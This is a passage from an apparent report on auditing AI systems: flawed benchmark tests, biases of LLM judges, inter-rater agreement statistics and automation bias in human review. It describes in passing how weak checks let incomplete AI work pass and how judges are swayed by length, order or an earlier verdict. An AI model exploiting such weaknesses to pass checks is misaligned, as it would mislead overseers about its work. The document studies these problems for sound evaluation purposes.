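An automated filter analysed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents explored each task's code, ran its tests and studied how models had failed, repeating the investigation several times. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken. In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before looking at the software's analysis. They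 judged 249 tasks to be broken.

OpenAI reports that the agents identified the same broad kinds of flaw as the engineers, and that the engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The engineers were more likely to find several faults in one task. The largest difference was in tests that check too little, which engineers chose as the main flaw for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. This may be because a test that is too strict produces failed attempts for an agent to investigate, while one that is too lenient produces a pass, which gives the agent no reason to look further. To find a lenient test, a reviewer has to consider what it should have covered.

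Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks the filter had flagged. The other 445 may also contain flaws, and estimating how many would require reviewing a sample of them. It is also unclear how to adjust a model's score for the flaws. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so a score of 80% must include passes on broken tasks. Some of those passes may be correct solutions, and others may be incomplete work that met the tests' requirements.

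Some benchmarks other than SWE-Bench Pro are also flawed. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported on Epoch's reviews of eight others. Epoch verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the remaining four.

### Why automated checks miss failures

People often catch faults that break a criterion nobody had written down. The tests in SWE-bench Verified check what a fix does, but not how the code is written. In an earlier and smaller study, METR (2025) had its own staff look for faults beyond missing functionality, including too few tests, missing documentation, formatting errors and other code-quality problems. A developer could automate some of these checks and give an LLM judge a rubric for others. Much of what people catch can be added to the automated checks afterwards, but somebody has to notice the fault first, and a fault such as "this chart is too cluttered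 to be useful" is easier to recognise than to specify.

In other cases the criterion is clear but the judge lacks the information to apply it. A judge grading the electronics shop's assistant needs the warranty terms. Without them, a promise to take care of a dropped phone looks like good service. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a similar case from a collection of answers in which people had marked the errors. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to answer, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the researchers also showed it the passages, it flagged the error.

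Kumar and colleagues then varied what judges saw across seven datasets. In one, judges had to say whether a source supported the claims. The researchers scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Three judges, cheapest to most expensive | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Without the source | 0.565–0.587 |
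| With the source | 0.775–0.795 |

The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using a more expensive judge helped very little compared with supplying the source. A stronger model still can't detect a contradiction with a document it wasn't given, because its general knowledge won't include details such as a particular shop's warranty.

Giving a judge more material doesn't always help it catch errors. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source caught 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, and that hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors caught by 2 to 5 percentage points. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. An article can have many good summaries, so a judge that compares against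 one of them may object to harmless differences. These measurements deserve more confidence than the theory behind them, because only 32 of the 81 predictions that the researchers wrote down before testing met the standard they had set.

A judge with poor information can also make a system's answers worse if developers act on its reports. In one experiment, a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the system to revise without any feedback, the share rose to 87%.

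Even with clear criteria and all the relevant information, LLM judges can respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built at the RAND Corporation that rewrites an output without changing its substance and checks whether the grade changes. The tool makes the text longer or shorter, paraphrases it, or alters only blank lines, spacing and indentation. None of the four judges tested was reliable on every benchmark. The judges were more consistent when giving yes-or-no verdicts about harmful content than when scoring school essays from 1 to 6. On the essays, one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the expected score to only 40% of the paraphrased versions. On most of the benchmarks, layout changes reduced the judges' reliability more than wording changes did.

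These tests used only ten samples each, so 40% means four essays and the figures for individual judges are rough. But the problem they point to is serious for an audit that compares two versions of a system. If the new version writes longer answers and the judge's grades depend on length, the comparison will show a change in quality that may not exist.

The same researchers edited records of AI agents at work so that some broke the rubric and others complied, then asked AI judges to find the violations. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14, but it also wrongly flagged 4 of the 16 compliant records. The two judges would therefore give different, incorrect violation rates for the same agent.

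Order matters when a judge picks the better of two answers. In the 2023 paper introduced in the first section, Zheng and colleagues gave judges two similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4, the most consistent judge they tested, stuck to the same answer only 65% of the time and otherwise mostly favoured whichever came first. GPT-4 is an old model, but it still takes little effort to run each comparison in both orders, and an auditor can count it as a tie if the verdict changes. A judge that scores one answer at a time doesn't have this problem.

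Model judges may also favour their own work. In Epoch's November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This doesn't show whether judges favour other models from their own family, but it is a reason to avoid having a model grade itself. Arnal and colleagues took this precaution when they screened their questions, using a Gemini model to grade a Claude model.

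Using a different judge doesn't remove bias, because the new judge has its own. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares safety labels from a GPT judge and a Llama judge for the same 16 small language models. The judges agreed on 75% of the answers in one benchmark and 81% in another, but their disagreements were enough to make the models' safety rankings highly unstable. A developer looking for the safest model might have chosen a different one depending on which judge's labels they used.

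### Where software does as well or better

People are no better than automated checks at many tasks, and clearly worse at some. A program can compare every refund in a log with a $100 limit, while a person's attention may lapse. Unit tests can run a code change in thousands of situations that a reader would have to imagine. They also usually give the same result each time, whereas the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged. These maintainers also knew that most of the changes had passed the tests, so the study measures what human review adds to testing and provides little evidence of how people would do without it.

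Software can even grade solutions that people have been unable to find. For its collection FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI looks for mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a program can check. Programs can also score answers to many optimisation problems. For example, a program can measure the length of a delivery route exactly, even if nobody knows the shortest one. A human expert could not improve that measurement and might introduce a mistake.

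Checking text against a source comes close to this when the text sticks to the source's wording. Kumar and colleagues built a checker from a small entailment model, which decides only whether one statement follows from another. It found 92.7% of the errors that people had marked, against 91.5% for an LLM judge with the same source, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their sources, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.522, barely better than guessing. The study compared two kinds of software using human labels as the standard, so it can't show that either outperforms people. Other work does show software outperforming people. Meta found that an LLM judge did better than its human reviewers on one dimension of quality, and software can expose errors in answer keys that people write.

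Software does best when the criterion is complete enough to compute and the check has access to all the relevant information. A route's length meets both conditions, and so does a refund limit if the program reads the payment record as well as the conversation. A maintainer's decision to merge code doesn't, because the standard depends partly on what the maintainer knows about the project. The difficulty of the task matters much less, since a solution to an unsolved mathematical problem can be easy to grade, while a simple chart may need a designer to judge it.

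The work that needs human checking also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. An auditor who relies on an old comparison may keep paying people to check something that rarely goes wrong and miss new kinds of failure.

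## How far can human reviewers be trusted?

Auditors use people's labels to measure and correct the errors of automated checks, so errors in those labels carry over into the audit's results. Auditors usually test reviewers by having two or more of them label the same items independently and counting how often they agree. This test is simple to run because it needs no reference labels, but the results are easy to misread.

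### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items that get the same label from both reviewers. It is a poor measure when failures are rare, because two reviewers who pass almost everything will agree on almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would match if each flagged items at their own rate but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In both cases below, two reviewers label 100 items and agree on 90.

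| | Each flags 10 | Each flags 50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 5 | 45 |
| Only one flags | 10 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 85 | 45 |
| Chance agreement | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

In the first case, when one reviewer flags an item, the other flags it only half the time. This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to count failures, and the 90% figure doesn't show it.

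Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh when one label dominates. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.88 for the first case and 0.80 for the second, which reverses their order under kappa. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between the two statistics for two LLM judges that agreed on 80% of items, with a kappa of 0.48 and an AC1 of 0.68. An auditor should therefore publish the counts (both flagged, one flagged, neither flagged) along with whichever statistic they prefer.

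Basic kappa also requires exactly two raters and treats every disagreement as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, allows for missing labels, and can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) uses alpha for three LLM judges that scored the same test runs. It reports values of 0.63 to 0.75 for how badly the tested model behaved, but only −0.04 to 0.15 for how realistic the test scenario was. The judges and the runs were largely the same, so the difference probably comes from what the judges were asked to rate. Auditors should measure agreement separately for each criterion.

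Agreement between reviewers also depends on the form of the answer they give. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people labelled answers from Gemini models for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The first version of the paper reported a kappa of 0.71 for three of these raters and presented it as proof that the concept was well defined. The researchers later withdrew that figure. The recalculated average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.58 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.21 for scores from 1 to 5. Some of that drop may arise because an ordinary kappa counts near misses as full disagreements. The 0.58 leaves out one pair, because one of its members gave all 18 shared items the same label.

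### Recent figures

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) includes one of the larger recent checks. The benchmark asks 16 models to help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing results, in wording that ranges from blatant to well disguised, and it also includes legitimate requests. LLM judges decided whether each of 21,600 responses complied or refused. Three people independently labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, 200 for each type of wording, of which 997 were usable. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters.

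| Wording of the request | All three people agree | Fleiss' kappa | GPT-5.5 judge matches the majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most overt | 79.5% | 0.62 | 87.5% |
| Overt | 92.5% | 0.90 | 93.0% |
| Covert | 77.2% | 0.66 | 77.7% |
| Most covert | 94.0% | 0.90 | 96.5% |
| Legitimate | 98.0% | 0.84 | 99.0% |
| All | 88.3% | 0.88 | 90.8% |

People agreed least often on the covert requests, but they agreed on 94% of the most covert ones, so disguise can't be the whole explanation. A better explanation may be the kind of help requested. The researchers wrote the "most overt" and "covert" versions by hand, often as requests for advice, such as how to write up an unfinished experiment. A model then turned these into the "overt" and "most covert" versions, which ask for a specific product, such as a table row and its caption. It is probably easier to tell whether a response contains a made-up table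 row than whether general advice amounts to helping.

Kappa was lowest for the most overt requests. Models refused most of these, which raises chance agreement. The overall kappa of 0.88 is inflated because legitimate requests had their own pair of labels, and pooling them with the rest lowers chance agreement. With only two labels, the same raw agreement could give a kappa of at most about 0.84.

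Experts often disagree about the quality of professional work. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, people from the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a win against a tie as half an agreement. Two people picking winners at random would agree 50% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

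In HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, physicians decide whether an answer to a health question meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Much of the agreement in the remaining cases could be due to chance, because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met and two people guessing at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4.

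Two neuroradiologists agreed much more closely in *BrainTRACE* (2026). They graded 60 steps of AI reasoning about brain scans, blind to each other and to an LLM judge. Their weighted kappa, which counts larger differences for more, was 0.82 for quality on a five-point scale. Their ordinary kappa was 0.77 for whether a step contained a critical error. These figures use scores from after one radiologist regraded the steps, once the team had settled what the rubric meant, which may have raised their agreement. The LLM judge raised no false alarms about critical errors but caught only 48% of those flagged by one radiologist and 54% of those flagged by the other. These percentages are rough because the steps came from only ten cases.

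Agreement can also depend on which system people are grading. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians graded the same 5,750 answers to medical questions. Macro F1, used here to measure agreement between the groups, fell below 0.6 in about 6% of cases for the three models with the best agreement, but in about 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor who compares two systems and reports one overall agreement figure could miss that the labels for one of them are much less reliable.

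Many evaluations compare an LLM judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In 2023, for example, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. This doesn't show that such a judge is as good as a person unless agreement measures accuracy.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

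Suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. A majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Suppose three reviewers are each right on 80% of items and make their errors independently. Their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they instead make exactly the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time, no better than a single reviewer. The more accurate group has much lower agreement. Any two of its members agree on only 68% of items, for a kappa of 0.36 if half the items are failures, while the reviewers who share the same errors agree on every item.

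Real reviewers usually share some errors. They may, for example, have learned the electronics shop's warranty terms from the same faulty summary. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time overall, but 10% of items mislead everyone and errors on the rest are independent. A majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time, and adding more reviewers can't raise that above 90%. Voting makes matters worse on items that most people get wrong. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. This is a particular danger with harms that only a few reviewers have the experience to recognise.

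*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) shows how an evaluation can test human reviewers and an automated grader in the same way. Three chief physicians graded a model's answers to 159 items without seeing each other's verdicts or the automated grader's. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth deciding where those two disagreed. The automated grader passed if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average.

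This is a good test of whether the grader would stand out in a group of physicians, but it can't detect an error that all the physicians make. The second way to pass also gets easier with less data, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval. Auditors who borrow this design should drop that option or set a minimum sample size.

High agreement means even less when the reviewer isn't blind to the automated verdict. Chen and colleagues checked the LLM judges they had used to test Brain Researcher, a platform for AI agents that analyse brain scans. They drew a random 20% of the scored results (272 items) and reviewed each by hand against the recorded automated verdict. They report 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.94. All 11 discrepancies concerned how well a source supported a claim, and the judge was too strict in most of them. But they could apparently see the verdicts as they reviewed,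 which can sway people. The 96% is therefore evidence that reviewers rarely overruled the judges, and blind reviewers might have agreed with them less often.

### When the experts are wrong

Reference answers written by specialists can be wrong. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists supplied 50 unpublished physics problems with solutions that a program could check. In the first marking, GPT-6 Astra failed several of them. When the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle mistakes, and in every such case the model's answer matched the corrected solution. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

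These were specialists on problems in their own areas, so recruiting better-qualified people would have done little to prevent the mistakes. A strong model's answer gave them a reason to recheck their work. But reviewers recheck for this reason only when the model appears to have failed, so if the model and the reference answer share a mistake, the model's answer will be marked correct.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, studied the problem on a larger scale. Faculty and graduate researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined six physics benchmarks, with each problem going to someone who knew its subfield. They traced 308 apparent model errors to three causes:

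| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 31% |
| Model was wrong | 19 | 6% |

One question asked for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, though their answers differ by a factor of four. In another case, a grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Even questions that researchers had written specifically for benchmarks were often faulty. Of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, the reviewers repaired 29 and discarded one. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

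On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They could therefore find correct answers that had been rejected but not wrong answers that had been accepted, so their corrections may make the model look somewhat too good. This bias does not easily explain their main finding, that when a capable system and an expert's answer key disagree, the key may well be wrong. An auditor should have someone solve the problem from scratch before recording a failure.

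### When more than one label is reasonable

Many audit questions have no single right answer, so disagreement between reviewers doesn't necessarily mean that one of them has made a mistake. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues had three groups of US raters label the same online comments, many of which mentioned Black or LGBTQ people. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. The raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to which comments they labelled toxic. If an auditor combined such labels by majority vote, the result would depend on how many people they had recruited from each group.

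*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why labels for the same item vary. Reviewers may interpret the item or the criterion differently. They may make mistakes, for example through a lapse in attention. Or they may think two labels are reasonable but have to pick one.

How reviewers label a reply they find ambiguous can change a result a great deal. Suppose 100 people read a support assistant's promise to "take care of" a dropped phone. Thirty think it can only be a promise of free repair, ten think it can only be a courtesy, and sixty think either reading is reasonable. The share who label the reply a violation will be 30% if the sixty give the assistant the benefit of the doubt and 90% if they side with the customer, even though people's views of the reply are the same in both cases.

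Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting reviewers select every label they consider reasonable. The auditor would then learn that 90 people consider "violation" reasonable and 70 consider "acceptable" reasonable, which a forced choice conceals. Forced choices can also mislead an auditor who is choosing an LLM judge, because a judge may select the same labels as people when allowed several, but a different one when limited to one. When the researchers compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual method led them to a model that performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for ambiguity.

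HealthBench gives some evidence that replacing individual reviewers would remove little disagreement. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was random. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

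Physicians disagreed more often when a question lacked information than when the medicine itself was uncertain. A separate group of physicians had sorted some of the questions by kind of uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians may find it easy to agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, but when they aren't told the patient's age, they have to guess it, and their guesses will differ. The kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, however, so most of it would remain even if the cases were better written.

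When two reviewers disagree, an auditor can start by giving both any missing facts and asking again. If they still disagree, the auditor can ask each to point to the part of the criterion that supports their label. A reviewer who has overlooked a sentence will usually change the label. If both have read everything and can defend their reading, the criterion allows both readings, and the disagreement goes to adjudication.

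Adjudication settles which label the audit will use, but the report should still include the disagreement. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 200 conversations from the shop. They all label 10 as violations, and they still disagree about 8 more because the rule about promises is unclear. The auditor can report that 5% of the sample breaks policy on any reading of the rule and 9% does on the stricter reading, which the warranty team has adopted. The report should also describe who the reviewers were and keep their original labels, so a reader who prefers the other reading can recalculate the rate.

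### Tiredness, expertise and hidden help from AI

Reviewers also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For atypia, a borderline diagnosis, the pathologists repeated their earlier finding only 53% of the time. No HealthBench reviewer graded the same case twice, so an unknown share of the disagreement there may come from individual reviewers' inconsistency.

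Tiredness is one possible cause, but the pathology figure doesn't isolate it. An auditor can test for it by repeating some items early and late in a session and checking whether reviewers change their verdicts more often, or flag less, as the session goes on. Presenting items in random order also helps, because if everyone reviews one system in the morning and the other in the afternoon, tiredness may look like a difference between the systems. Time pressure matters as well. The BrainTRACE radiologists spent about an hour on 60 steps, or a minute per step, while GDPval's experts took over an hour for one comparison, yet a report could describe both simply as "expert review".

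Expertise clearly matters when a reviewer has to work out the right answer, as in the physics benchmarks. It is less clear how closely that expertise has to match the item under review. In HealthBench, physicians who graded cases in their own specialty agreed with colleagues no more often than other physicians did. However, Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

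Reviewers who secretly use AI cause a different problem, because their errors are no longer independent. If three people paste the same output into the same chatbot, their answers are likely to agree, but only because they come from the same source. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired people on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on records of their typing and a classifier for machine-written text. In a follow-up, the estimate was about 30%. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by roughly half.

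Those estimates date from the early months of ChatGPT and concern writing. AI use is probably more common now, and it is harder to detect in a yes-or-no label, which contains no prose to analyse. Experts use AI too. Chandra and colleagues disclose that some of the physicists who contributed to TheoPhysEval used AI to help solve their own problems. Declared help is much less of a problem, because the auditor can check those items separately.

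The worst case is a reviewer who consults the same model that the audit uses as its judge. Suppose that, for the shop's log of 10,000 conversations, a third of the human labels are copied from the judge and the rest are correct. A third of the judge's 552 false alarms then count as real violations, and a third of the 160 violations it missed count as acceptable. Its sensitivity appears to be about 89% instead of 80%, and its false-positive rate about 4% instead of 6%. The auditor would overestimate the judge's accuracy because the copied labels, which were meant to correct its errors, would hide some of them.

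A ban on using AI is hard to enforce when people review at home, so auditors need some way to check whether reviewers follow it. They can have reviewers label part of the sample in a supervised session without access to AI, then compare how often the supervised and unsupervised labels match the AI judge's. If the unsupervised labels match much more often on similar items, some of them probably came from AI.

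## Does seeing the machine's verdict help reviewers or sway them?

An audit can also show reviewers the automated verdict and ask them to confirm or correct it. This should be quicker than choosing a label from scratch, and the software may detect something the reviewer would have missed. But reviewers may accept verdicts they would have rejected if they had judged the output without seeing them.

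### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep a judgement close to the first value they see. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

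Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. In the electronics shop's log, a reviewer makes an error of commission by confirming one of the judge's 552 false alarms, and an error of omission by passing one of the 160 missed violations because the judge didn't flag it.

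Experts make these errors too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
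|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows how strongly a suggestion can sway a specialist, but not how often this happens in a clinic, because the AI product was simulated. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a larger simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice also lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The paper also says that people defer more when advice is harder to check. This is a problem for auditors, who tend to send people the items that are hardest to check.

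### Labelling with suggestions on the screen

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how seeing the machine's verdict affects text labelling in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The annotators, hired through the recruitment site Prolific, read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about community resources and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could apply any of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

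A control group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw labels suggested by GPT-4. One group saw them as a line of text, one as a line of text that named AI as the source, and one as highlighted options on the answer form. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston, which had their own set of labels.

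The suggestions didn't save time. New York's control group took 54 seconds per excerpt, while annotators took 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions and 91 with Llama's. In the Boston test, the average rose from 72 to 84 seconds. However, the assisted annotators also had to say how helpful each set of suggestions was, which would explain the whole difference with GPT-4 if it took them 12 to 25 seconds. The experiment therefore doesn't show that suggestions slow people down, but it gives no sign of a large saving either.

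Annotators who saw suggestions on the New York excerpts felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better than the control group on hidden comprehension questions. An auditor therefore shouldn't take reviewers' confidence as evidence that assistance is working.

Seeing GPT-4's suggestions changed the annotators' labels a great deal. Of the labels GPT-4 suggested, 40% were chosen by a majority of annotators who had not seen the suggestions, compared with 81% to 87% among those who had, depending on how the screen presented them. All five annotators agreed on 8% of the suggested labels without help and on 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. The label for people who based their vaccine decision on data went from 4 excerpts to 19, enough to change a reader's view of what had persuaded this community.

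These results don't prove that the new labels were worse. The task had no settled answer key, and someone choosing among 20 labels may overlook one that fits until a model suggests it. The annotators were also crowdworkers on a subjective task, where many wrong suggestions look plausible. Most evidence on anchoring in text labelling comes from similar settings, so specialists applying a precise rule may well be harder to sway. The mammogram study suggests that they would still be swayed fairly often.

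Giving reviewers the same suggestions can also raise agreement without making them more accurate, just as secret use of the same chatbot can. In a feasibility test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The test covered only one paper, so it is weak evidence.

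### Circular validation

Schroeder and colleagues then used these labels as the reference for measuring the models, as an auditor would. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are in the reference with the share of the reference labels that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

| Reference labels for the New York excerpts | GPT-4's F1 | Llama's F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
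| Unaided annotators | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Annotators who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Neither model had improved. Each model's verdict influenced the reviewer's label, and the model was then scored against that label. When a reviewer accepted a wrong verdict, the model's error was counted as a correct answer.

Some of the increase may be real, because reviewers may have accepted correct suggestions, but an auditor who has only assisted labels can't tell how much. Taking the suggestions from a different model may not solve the problem. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against those of unaided people, so the two models probably applied some labels in similar ways that people didn't.

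This error carries over into the audit's main result. Suppose reviewers in the shop example would label every conversation correctly on their own, but after seeing the judge's verdicts, they adopt them in half the cases where they would have disagreed. They record 276 of its false alarms as violations and pass 80 of the violations it missed, which makes 996 violations in 10,000 conversations instead of 800. As with labels copied from the judge, its sensitivity then looks too high (92%) and its false-positive rate too low (3%). If the auditor uses these figures to correct the judge's raw rate of 11.9%, the result is 10% instead of the true 8%. Collecting more labels in the same way would reduce the estimate's random error but not this bias.

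LLM judges can also be swayed by an earlier verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave eight of them 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5, sometimes with a random low score that the prompt presented as an earlier verdict. Seven of the eight gave lower scores on average when they saw it. Telling the judges to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the overall effect. In a separate test on a company's classification data, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of the corrections to errors and overturned 10% of correct judgements. If an audit uses a second judge to check the first, it should keep the first verdict out of the second judge's prompt.

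### What assistance can add

The best case for assistance comes from critiques, which give the reviewer a specific fault to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to quote a passage of code and explain what was wrong with it. Contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed code with and without CriticGPT's critiques. Those with help started from its critique and could delete, edit or add to it. Other contractors rated the finished critiques without knowing where they came from.

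OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people using CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, outperformed unaided people 60% of the time. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of unaided people but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. These reviewers often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

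McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison makes the critic look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed an incorrect critique. Even so, running the critic is an easy way to choose which approved answers to read again.

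CriticGPT is now more than two years old, and newer models can find more flaws. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers, one system found 64% of the known critical flaws, while human reviews found 31%. That comparison doesn't test whether AI helps human reviewers, though, and two other recent studies show that people don't automatically benefit from a capable assistant.

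In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, with a short explanation of each. On questions where the model had little confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong. People mostly adopted good suggestions and seldom caught bad ones, although auditors usually add human reviewers to catch bad ones.

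In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 engineering students look for vague or contradictory statements in the specifications of two video games, once with ChatGPT and once without. The students' F1 scores were about 8% higher without ChatGPT, although the uncertainty intervals overlapped. ChatGPT also saved them no time, and those who started with it improved less by the second session. The students were novices using models from early 2025, so the result is mainly a reason not to train new reviewers with the assistant from the start.

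*WhoSaidIt* gives a better idea of what people overlook. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe how the language-learning company Duolingo revised labels for short texts in 11 languages. The labels record what a sentence implies about its speaker, for example that the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. The original annotators were nearly always right when they applied a label, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but they often found only about half of the sentences that should have had one. Models found some of the sentences the annotators had missed, including an Italian one meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

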